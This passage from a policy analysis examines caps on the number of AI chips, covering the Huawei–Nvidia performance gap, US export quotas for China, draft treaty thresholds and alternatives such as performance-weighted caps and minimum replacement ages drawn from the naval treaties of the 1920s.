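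Huawei's stated strategy is to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, more than five times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's rack. Each Ascend chip has only about a third of a Blackwell chip's performance, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the larger number more than makes up for this. Under a unit cap, however, the CloudMatrix would use 384 slots to supply less than twice the computing power that Nvidia gets from 72.

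Huawei has made its chips weaker to produce more of them. The Ascend 910C has two compute dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because a smaller share of them contain defects. That is sensible when factory capacity is scarce, but under a cap a weaker chip would count as much as a stronger one. Huawei would then have a reason to return to larger dies, even though more of them would be defective.

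### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

One data centre shows how the number and quality of chips each contribute to the gap. In their Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's AI campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that a chip enters service four months after its sale.

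An estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips are in operation. Together they supply 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. If it used only Blackwell chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, it would have roughly 450,000 of them, four times as many chips as Horinger. A cap of 113,000 chips per site would remove that difference in numbers, but Colossus 2 would still have about 3.5 times as much computing power because its chips would be better.

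Newer chips may even lower Horinger's average computing power per chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the next building, due in early 2028, will add about 37,000 H100-equivalents, probably with some 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Each of those chips would equal about half an H100, compared with 0.76 of an H100 for a 910C.

The gap between the companies' best chips is also growing. The B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and the Ascend 950 2 quadrillion, a ratio of almost seven. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027, based on its reading of the two companies' plans. McGuire expected a ratio of 17 by the second half of that year.

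Huawei has since brought its plans forward and now intends to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If it keeps to these dates, the gap may not grow as much. Huawei also promises a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly from faster arithmetic on short numbers. Even so, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's chips to remain about four years behind Nvidia's until 2030.

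### Would the weaker side sign?

Whether an equal cap helps a country with weaker chips depends on how it would fare without one. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but it also makes fewer of them, so a low enough limit would help it catch up. The next table applies the same yearly production limit to both companies and holds the performance of each company's average chip at its 2026 level.

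| Limit for each company | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26-fold |
| 5.9 million chips | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26-fold |
| 3 million chips | 0.88 million | 11.7 million | 13-fold |
| 1.5 million chips | 0.88 million | 5.8 million | 6.6-fold |
| 1 million chips | 0.59 million | 3.9 million | 6.6-fold |

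A limit of 1.5 million would cut Nvidia's output by three-quarters and leave Huawei's unchanged. A Chinese government that expected to stay far behind could well prefer it to no limit, and an American government could reject it for the same reason. Lowering the limit further would not reduce Nvidia's advantage. In practice the advantage would probably exceed 6.6-fold, because Nvidia would use its quota for its best chips, as the Japanese carmakers did.

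The same applies to chips already in use. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which is a sevenfold difference. If both countries had the same number of chips, averaging 2.3 H100-equivalents each in the United States and 0.6 in China, the difference would be less than fourfold. To reach equal numbers, the United States would have to give up a large share of its chips or China would need time to buy many more.

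China's view also depends on whether it expects to make far more chips later. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, an 18-fold increase in China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's compute dies, could let Huawei produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A low, permanent cap would prevent this, since much of the growth would come from making more chips. McGuire considers the strategy of making more chips hopeless in the short term. He estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. If he is right, China would give up little by signing a cap for a few years, but much more by signing one without an end date.

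A higher limit for the side with weaker chips could make up for the difference in quality. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, and also set a higher maximum for Soviet submarine launchers. The American government could defend these limits because it led in multiple warheads and had more long-range bombers. With chips of 2.3 and 0.6 H100-equivalents, the side with weaker chips would need a limit about 3.8 times as high to have equal computing power.

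It would be hard to win domestic support for such a ratio. In 1972 the US Congress responded to SALT I with a resolution, proposed by Senator Henry Jackson, asking that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The ratio would also go out of date whenever one side released a better chip, reviving the disputes over quality that a simple count avoids.

Foreign chips are another way to close the gap. Under a full cap, a Chinese company that replaced an Ascend 950 with a B300 would gain about 2 H100-equivalents without using another slot, so China would have more reason to import or smuggle the best chips. But importing them would hurt Huawei, and Beijing has tried to protect its own manufacturers. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that Chinese officials told companies to avoid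 buying Nvidia's H200 unless necessary. Under a cap, this kind of protection would sacrifice more computing power, because weaker Chinese chips would take up slots that stronger foreign chips could fill. China might refuse to sign if it had to depend on American export licences to make good use of its slots.

### What could slow replacement

Owners can replace chips only as fast as factories supply new ones. The head of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, said the company's most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, a statement CNAS cited in January 2026. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had already sold its entire output for the year.

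A shortage of new chips could delay replacement in the first year or two of a cap, but it would not keep old chips in place for long, because a cap would free the chips that now go towards expansion. CNAS puts Nvidia's total sales of Hopper chips at 4.3 million by the end of 2025. At its 2026 rate of production, Nvidia could replace them all in less than nine months.

Huawei's customers would have a harder time. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, which makes them less suitable for many tasks. Huawei can't meet demand in China and has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global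 AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

An owner of Ascend 910Cs also has little reason to replace them with 950s for 8-bit or 16-bit work, because the 950 is about a third slower. The 950 is more attractive for work that can use 4-bit numbers. So for now, a cap would mainly speed up replacement in countries that can buy Nvidia's chips, and the supply problems would widen the gap between the two sides.

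Scarce memory also affects the design of new chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra was first reported to have a terabyte of memory, but more recent reports mention versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. A cap on production could reverse this decline, because manufacturers could divide the same supply of memory among fewer chips. Each chip allowed under the cap would then be better at running large models.

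Electricity could limit upgrades more firmly. A data centre that runs 100,000 H100s needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which is enough for only 70,000 B200s. If each B200 supplies 2.3 H100-equivalents, the owner's computing power rises by 61%, instead of the 130% that replacing every chip would give, and 30,000 slots stay empty. The cap then has no effect, because the power runs out first. But a power shortage can encourage owners to switch to more efficient chips, and Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

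China has less trouble supplying electricity than the United States. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how building power plants quickly could help China narrow the gap in AI. Plentiful electricity is most useful for running many inefficient chips, which a tight unit cap would forbid. But if American data centres lacked the power to run the full number of the newest chips allowed, the gap between the two countries under equal caps would be smaller than the chips' speeds suggest.

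A cap might also slow chip development, which manufacturers fund from their sales. If the world's owners could hold 15 million AI chips in total and replaced them every five years, they would buy 3 million a year, about half of what Nvidia alone makes in 2026. Higher prices could make up for some of the lost revenue. When the old chip in the earlier example does $20,000 worth of work a year, its owner would pay up to $24,000 a year for the new one, compared with the $10,000 it costs. Japanese carmakers similarly earned about $1,000 extra per car when the quota was tightest. Chip manufacturers could spend some of their extra income on research.

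Some progress would also continue through chips the cap doesn't cover. Huawei plans to stack compute dies in its AI chips from 2030, but is using the method in phone chips first. Phones sell in the tens of millions, so its factories can practice on small, cool chips before attempting large, hot ones. A cap would therefore probably slow advances in manufacturing less than advances in designs useful only for AI.

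If a cap did halve Rahman's 36% rate of improvement, chip performance would double every 4.2 years instead of every 2.3. This would slow the growth in computing power and also help the weaker side. If two rival countries had the same number of chips, one that stayed four years behind would eventually have about half of the other's computing power, instead of less than a third.

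## Chip limits that governments and researchers have drafted

Most real limits on AI chips are American export rules, because US companies design the chips that other countries most want to buy. Researchers who favour an international agreement have drafted others. The table shows what each limit counts and what happens when a buyer chooses a more powerful chip.

| Limit | What it counts | Effect of a more powerful chip | Status in late 2026 |
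|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on sales to China (2026) | Half of US shipments of the same model | A performance ceiling excludes it | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| US quotas for Chinese customers (2026) | H200s and similar chips | The same ceiling excludes it | Little used |
| United Arab Emirates import plan (2025) | 500,000 top chips a year | The quota supplies more computing power | Smaller licences followed |
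| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 790 million TPP per country | Fewer chips fit | Never enforced, rescinded |
| US rule on remote access (2026) | 12 million TPP | Fewer chips fit | In force |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | 16 H100-equivalents | Fewer chips fit | Proposal |

Of these, only the Emirati plan would have let a buyer fill every slot with the newest chip available.

### The rule on sales to China

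Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, then issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

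| | H200 | AMD MI325X | B200 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 20,900 | 36,000 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| Memory (GB) | 141 | 256 | 180 | None |

The TPP ceiling is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP. A Blackwell chip is far over both limits, so a Chinese buyer can't use the rule to move up a generation. An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications, but it may test a sample instead of every chip.

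The Bureau described the limit on volume in two ways. In the preamble, it wrote that exports to China may not exceed 50% of the "total product shipped" to customers for use in the United States. The binding text instead sets the limit at "50 percent of the aggregate TPP" shipped to US customers for the same chips since they went on sale. That looks like a switch from counting chips to measuring computing power, but it makes no difference when both sides of the comparison are the same model. If *p* is the TPP of one chip, then

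$$n_{\text{China}}\,p \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_{\text{US}}\,p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_{\text{China}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_{\text{US}}.$$

The TPP cancels out because an exporter cannot pool different models in one calculation. In practice, the rule caps the number of units of each model separately, under a common performance ceiling.

This limit, half of total US purchases of the H200, has almost stopped growing because American buyers began moving to the newer Blackwell chips in early 2025. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, about 85% of them to US customers, which would allow China to buy up to 850,000. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have a limit of zero because it would have no US sales.

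Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. The total would reach 2.3 million if officials also approved every older model that the rule covers, but CNAS expects them to favour the two chips on which the government collects a 25% tariff. CNAS estimated that 900,000 was more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. Epoch AI has since estimated Huawei's output that year at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which would make the two amounts about equal, since an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100.

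The administration can also change the limit or approve exports above it at any time, so CNAS calls it a statement of current policy. Officials could apply the same formula to a newer generation of chips. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell packages outside China by October 2025. If 85% of them went to American customers, the formula would let China buy half that share, which is about 1.3 million packages or 3.2 million H100-equivalents. That is almost four times the computing power of the 850,000 H200s.

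### Quotas for each customer

News reports in March 2026 said that US officials were considering a further limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese customer. Each MI325X would count as one H200 toward that limit, although it has about 32% more processing performance and 82% more memory. A customer that filled its quota with MI325Xs would have about 99,000 H100-equivalents instead of 75,000. The quota would count chips without regard to generation, but the performance ceiling keeps the difference to about a third. Without that ceiling, the same customer could buy 75,000 B300s, or about 190,000 H100-equivalents.

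By August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported a higher American allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. At that limit, the ten companies Washington had approved could have bought a million chips in total, which is above CNAS's estimate for the rule on volume, whereas the 750,000 they could have bought at 75,000 each is within it.

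A quota per customer limits a whole country only if the number of customers is fixed and none of them is a front for another buyer. Otherwise, a buyer can get another quota by creating a new customer. CNAS points out that chips can change hands once they are inside China, and that Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.

China also considered limiting the number of chips its companies could buy, and the limit it considered was much tighter than the US one. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that the government might let companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese firms had requested. The source is a hardware news site and the plan was not final, but the limit fits China's other efforts to protect its chipmakers.

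In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who had just replaced Jensen Huang, said the company was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

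If an H200 sells for about $30,000, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips. That is consistent with Reuters' report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. It is harder to reconcile with another Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s, worth about $18 billion at that price, were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales, or the count may be too high. Either way, American quotas had little effect on how many H200s reached the mainland in 2026.

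These quotas name particular models, so better hardware does not loosen them by itself. A quota of 75,000 H200s will allow the same computing power in 2030 as in 2026. But the quotas could loosen when the two sides renegotiate. As the H200 ages, Chinese buyers will want a newer chip and Nvidia will want to sell it. If officials kept the number at 75,000 and replaced "H200" with "B200", each customer's quota would rise to about 172,000 H100-equivalents.

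### A fixed ratio of computing power

The US government has defended H200 sales partly by arguing that the chip is a generation behind. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) reply in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that enough older chips can still support competitive AI models. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Phillips-Robins used to advise the US Commerce Secretary. They want export policy to focus on each country's total computing power.

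They estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much AI computing power as China. They suggest aiming for a lead of about 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow some exports. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version in which officials would approve sales only while the American lead was at least 10 to 1.

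Phillips-Robins and Tan would also restrict quality, but their limit would change over time. American companies could sell chips to China only if they were no better than the best ones China makes in commercial quantities. The H200 would fail this test today, since it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. The quality of the chips that China may buy would then rise with Huawei's progress instead of Nvidia's.

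The number of chips allowed follows from the ratio. If the United States has computing power *U*, China has *S*, and the target ratio is *r*, then exports may add at most

$$E = \frac{U}{r} - S.$$

If the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents, China has 2 million, and the target ratio is 8 to 1, China could import 500,000 more, for a total of 2.5 million. If both countries' stocks doubled, China's import allowance would double too. A ratio therefore preserves one country's lead but does not limit either country's total computing power. That suits Phillips-Robins and Tan, who want to protect an American advantage, but it would not help a government that wanted to slow AI development everywhere.

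The formula is also very sensitive to errors, because the allowance is a small difference between two large estimates. If China had 2.25 million H100-equivalents rather than 2 million, the correct allowance would be 250,000, half the original figure. Errors of this size are likely. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration put Huawei's 2025 production capacity at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. If each chip had 0.76 times the performance of an H100, as the 910C does, the two estimates would differ by about 456,000 H100-equivalents, almost the entire allowance in the example.

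Moolenaar suggests that the US intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are suited to this kind of commercial research, and they warn that one wrong estimate would affect a full year of orders. Those chips would stay in use for years after anyone corrected the estimate. They think officials can manage the problem by deciding in advance whether selling too many chips or too few would be worse, and setting the ratio accordingly. A plain count of H200s avoids this problem because Nvidia's sales records are enough to check it.

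### The plan for the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year. It would last until at least 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42, an Emirati technology company, would receive a fifth of the chips, and American companies with data centres in the country would receive most of the rest.

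This comes closest to a large-scale quota that ignores chip generation. The reported terms fixed the number of chips but allowed whatever quality the market offered. If the chips were Blackwell packages, 500,000 a year would supply about 1.25 million H100-equivalents annually. By 2030, the same number of new chips would supply about 5.8 million if performance per chip grew at Rahman's 36% a year, or about 13 million at the 60% that Epoch AI found for leading supercomputers. A government that approved the plan in 2025 could not have known how much computing power it was approving for 2030.

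The figure came from people familiar with the negotiations, and the licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Microsoft said that month that it had permission to send its Emirati data centres GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s. That is about 19,000 H100-equivalents, or some 7,600 GB300s. Officials measured these licences in computing power, although the reported plan had counted chips.

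### Limits stated in processing performance

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the most detailed chip quotas that any government has published. It set no limits on about 18 close allies, kept existing restrictions on countries such as China and Russia, and allotted most other countries 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027. Companies could apply for larger allowances if they met security standards. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year did not count against the country's allocation.

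Officials told the public that the allocation was about 50,000 advanced GPUs. That was correct for the H100, but the law set the limit in TPP, so it would allow fewer chips with each new generation. The next table converts other limits in the same way.

| Limit | In H100s | In B200s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 million TPP per country | 49,900 | 21,900 | 14,600 |
| 26.9 million TPP per small buyer | 1,700 | 747 | 498 |
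| 12 million TPP of remote access | 758 | 333 | 222 |
| 16 H100-equivalents, by TPP | 16 | 7 | 4 |

A country that used its whole allocation on B200s would get 21,900 chips, compared with 49,900 if it bought H100s. But the B200s would have almost exactly the same total memory and about 5% more memory bandwidth.

For running AI agents, the newer chips would still be a much better use of the allocation. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the agent capacity of an H100. If so, 790 million TPP of GB300s would provide roughly seven times as much agent capacity as 790 million TPP of H100s. A TPP limit caps a country's total peak arithmetic speed, but the country can still gain capacity that TPP doesn't measure.

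The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau notes that nobody had enforced the rule, so the system was never tested. The rule's allocations failed because a new administration, the chip industry and several allies opposed them, so their failure is not evidence against the unit of measurement.

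The same November rule created a new limit in TPP to restrict Chinese companies from renting AI chips in foreign data centres, which they can do without importing any. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold also applies to separate data centres that work together as one, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

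Twelve million TPP is a low threshold for a large company. It equals 758 H200s, less than 1% of the 100,000 that James says one Chinese customer is allowed. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s could still train gpt-oss-120B, which takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about five months. The Bureau will consider applications above the threshold case by case, so crossing it does not lead to a ban. The Bureau also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which it considers less of a threat to national security.

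As chips improve, the rule will apply to smaller groups of them. The threshold is equivalent to 333 B200s, which would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-package racks. If performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, about 32 new chips would reach the threshold five years after the B200. The Bureau may then have to raise the threshold or process licences for very small installations. A limit on the number of chips would create the opposite problem, because officials would have to keep lowering it.

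### Treaty drafts

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and a matching memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

The two measures restrict different upgrades. A server of eight H100s has half the permitted computing power, but a server of eight B200s exceeds the limit. The computing power threshold would allow an owner sixteen H200s, but the memory threshold allows only nine.

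The draft would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². At half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen B200s would reach 10²⁴ in about 21 months, so a rule that counted sixteen chips of any generation would soon make secret training much easier. Scher and colleagues set the threshold in computing power so that reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would still take four years as chips improve.

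Better algorithms would still weaken the limit on training. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a fifth of what gpt-oss-120B required, and a year of sixfold algorithmic progress would close that gap. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient AI methods and allows the treaty's technical body to revise the thresholds. The research restrictions would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, since a few people with laptops can do some of this research.

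Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the same institute, give a simpler limit in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest a threshold at the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024, and would make it illegal to keep nine GPUs that powerful without international monitoring. Naming the year ties the limit to a fixed level of performance, but a treaty would need more precise wording. Nvidia launched both the H200 and the B200 in 2024, and eight H200s supply 8 H100-equivalents while eight B200s supply about 18. It is also unclear whether someone could keep eight chips from 2030 without monitoring. The first half of the suggestion implies not, because those chips would far exceed the level of eight 2024 GPUs, but someone who read only the second half might think it was legal.

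The production limits that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose are closer to a plain count. Negotiators could set them as a number of chips, regardless of generation, or in H100-equivalents, which would require factories to make fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer rules based on FLOP, which suggests that they would choose to limit computing power.

### Why so few limits ignore generations

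Export officials worry most about a rival getting the best chips, so they cap chip quality first and then quantity. Treaty drafters want to limit the size of the largest possible training run, so they start with computing power. Neither group has much reason to treat an H100 and a B300 as equal. The CFE negotiators could treat a T-55 and an M1A1 as equal because they mainly feared a massed attack, and the number of tanks was a reasonable measure of that threat.

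Limits stated as a number of chips are still used mostly in negotiations and news reports, where "500,000 chips" is easier to understand than a total in TPP. They also appear in rules about a single chip model, where counting chips and measuring computing power give the same answer. None of these limits caps a country's total stock of AI chips, old and new, the way the CFE Treaty capped tanks.

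## Ways to keep a limit steady as chips improve

Negotiators who want a cap to hold computing power steady can change what it counts, lower the number over time or restrict which chips countries may use. Suppose a treaty caps a country at 100,000 chips, and the country starts with 100,000 H100s. Suppose also that the 16-bit performance of new chips grows 1.36-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI reports. If the country replaces its whole fleet after six years, each new chip will be about 6.3 times as powerful as an H100 (1.36⁶). A cap that only counts chips would then allow the computing power of about 630,000 H100s.

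The table compares this with other rules. The last column repeats the calculation for chips that improve 1.6-fold a year, the rate in leading AI supercomputers.

| Rule | H100-equivalents after six years, at 1.36-fold a year | At 1.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count of 100,000 chips | 630,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Performance-weighted cap | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Count that falls 26% a year | 100,000 | 265,000 |
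| 100,000 chips, none faster than an H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 chips, none replaced before age six | 100,000, then 630,000 | 100,000, then 1,680,000 |
| 70 megawatts for the chips | 750,000 | 750,000 |

Under the power limit, the result is the same in both columns because it depends on how much work a chip does per watt. The table leaves out separate ceilings for each generation because they allow whatever total the negotiators choose, and limits on training runs because they do not restrict the fleet.

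### Weighting chips by performance

A performance-weighted cap gives each chip model *g* a weight *w<sub>g</sub>* and limits the weighted total:

$$\sum_g n_g\, w_g \le W.$$

If each chip is weighted by its speed relative to an H100 and the total weight is capped at *W* = 100,000, the country can have 100,000 H100s. Six years later, when new chips are about six times as fast, it can have about 16,000 of them, or a mixture such as 50,000 H100s and 7,900 new chips. TPP quotas and MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents already work this way.

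Weighting also removes most of the incentive to scrap working chips. Once a cap that counts all chips equally has been reached, replacing an H100 with one of the new chips adds 5.3 H100-equivalents. Under a weighted cap, the new chip uses 6.3 times as much of the limit as the H100, so the owner gains only from features the weight doesn't count, such as better memory or lower electricity bills.

Those gains can be large. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results from a test of coding agents, in which each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 1.4. Weighted by arithmetic speed, a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H200 as one. A country that exchanged 100,000 H200s for 40,000 GB300s would stay at its weighted limit but could run 2.3 million agents instead of 140,000.

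Weights based on a test of agents would capture this difference, but they would exaggerate how much faster the GB300 can train a model. They would also depend on how the owner connected the chips and managed stored data.

Owners could also manipulate a test. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that fixed benchmarks quickly become obsolete and that participants often submit software built specially for those benchmarks. Those participants want high scores, but an owner under a weighted cap would want a low one and could get it by running the official test with badly tuned software.

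Peak arithmetic speed is harder to understate because it follows from the chip's design. A manufacturer could still sell a chip with some of its circuits switched off, so that it counts for less toward the limit, and the owner could try to switch them on later. Inspectors would have to make sure that the circuits could not be switched back on.

### A count that falls every year

Negotiators can avoid weights by lowering the limit each year to offset the improvement they expect in chips. If they expect chips to improve by a factor of 1.36 a year, they divide the limit by 1.36 each year, a cut of about 26%. A limit of 100,000 chips would fall to 73,500 after one year, 54,100 after two and 15,800 after six. Inspectors do the same work as under a plain count.

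The result is only as good as the forecast:

| Actual improvement per year | H100-equivalents allowed after six years |
|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 47,000 |
| 1.36-fold | 100,000 |
| 1.6-fold | 265,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 537,000 |

Even past improvement is hard to measure precisely. The 90% confidence interval for Epoch AI's trend in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66% a year. Compounded over six years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 3.3. The cap would also make performance per chip harder to forecast, because it would encourage manufacturers to put more silicon into each package.

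Reviewing the cap every two years would help, provided the parties could agree on each new number, because errors in the planned rate of improvement compound. If the parties had planned for chips to improve 1.36-fold a year and the actual rate was 1.6-fold, the cap would be 38% too loose after two years and 165% too loose after six.

A falling count is hardest on a country that cannot buy new chips. If the country in the example still had only H100s after six years, it would have to give up 84% of them and keep 15,800 H100-equivalents. A country under export controls would have good reason to reject this rule, while one that can buy the newest chips could accept it without losing any computing power.

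### How the naval treaties slowed replacement

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 dealt with replacement much more directly than the CFE Treaty did. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first in Washington on 6 February 1922. It mainly covered capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the strongest warships. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing to stop all construction of these ships for ten years.

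*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924) combines several limits. The 1930 London treaty (reproduced by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended some of them and added new ones for smaller ships.

| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| New capital ships | None for ten years, with a few exceptions | None from 1931 to 1936, except some French and Italian ships |
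| Minimum age for replacement | 20 years for capital ships and aircraft carriers | 16 or 20 years for larger ships up to 10,000 tons, 12 or 16 for smaller ones, 13 for submarines |
| Largest ship | 35,000 tons for a capital ship | 2,000 tons for most submarines |
| Total tonnage | Capital ships: 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Separate totals for American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines |

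The treaty limited both total tonnage and the size of each ship, so a navy could not replace an old battleship with one twice as large, even after twenty years. With 525,000 tons, the United States could eventually have fifteen ships of the maximum size. The treaty also limited guns to 16 inches and barred builders from starting a replacement until 17 years after the old ship was completed.

Navies could also have used rebuilding as a loophole. The 1922 treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an existing ship, but most navies could not change the ship's side armour or the calibre and number of its main guns. When a replacement was complete, the owner had six months to make the old ship unfit for war by removing its guns, ammunition, radio and other equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping it.

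The treaty included a timetable for each navy, with separate columns for ships from before and after the 1916 Battle of Jutland. The United States would have fifteen older ships and three newer ones until 1933. It would then gradually replace the older ships until, by 1941, it had fifteen ships, all newer.

The London treaty postponed that timetable. The United States and Britain had each expected to start building ten capital ships between 1931 and 1936, and both gave up the right to do so. The US Navy received no new battleship between the *West Virginia* in 1923 and the *North Carolina* in 1941. Britain completed two in 1927, under an exception in the 1922 Washington treaty, and no more until 1940.

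The ban on construction was the main reason navies replaced few battleships. The first regular American and British replacements under the twenty-year rule would have begun in 1931, but the London treaty stopped them, and both treaties' limits expired at the end of 1936 after Japan decided to leave. The twenty-year rule for battleships was therefore barely tested on its own. Naval Gazing (2019) reports that Britain had earlier proposed raising the replacement age to 25 years to save money. A further treaty in 1936 set it at 26, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

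Navies also shifted modernisation to ships that the rules covered less strictly. *Warships After London* (Seaforth Publishing, 2020) notes that the Washington treaty did not restrain the building of auxiliary vessels and submarines in the same way. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the size limit, until the London treaty limited their numbers and tonnage.

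### Minimum ages for chips

A treaty could similarly forbid owners from replacing a chip before it reaches a certain age. With a minimum of six years, the country in the example would stay at 100,000 H100-equivalents for six years and then jump to 630,000. With a minimum of ten, it would jump to about 2.2 million after ten years. If the original chips had different ages, the increase would start earlier and be more gradual.

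A minimum age for replacing chips suits an agreement that needs to last only a few years. It also stops owners from scrapping profitable chips early, which a simple cap on the number of chips encourages. However, the longer owners must keep a chip, the more computing power they gain when they replace it. The naval treaties prevented similar gains by limiting the size of new ships.

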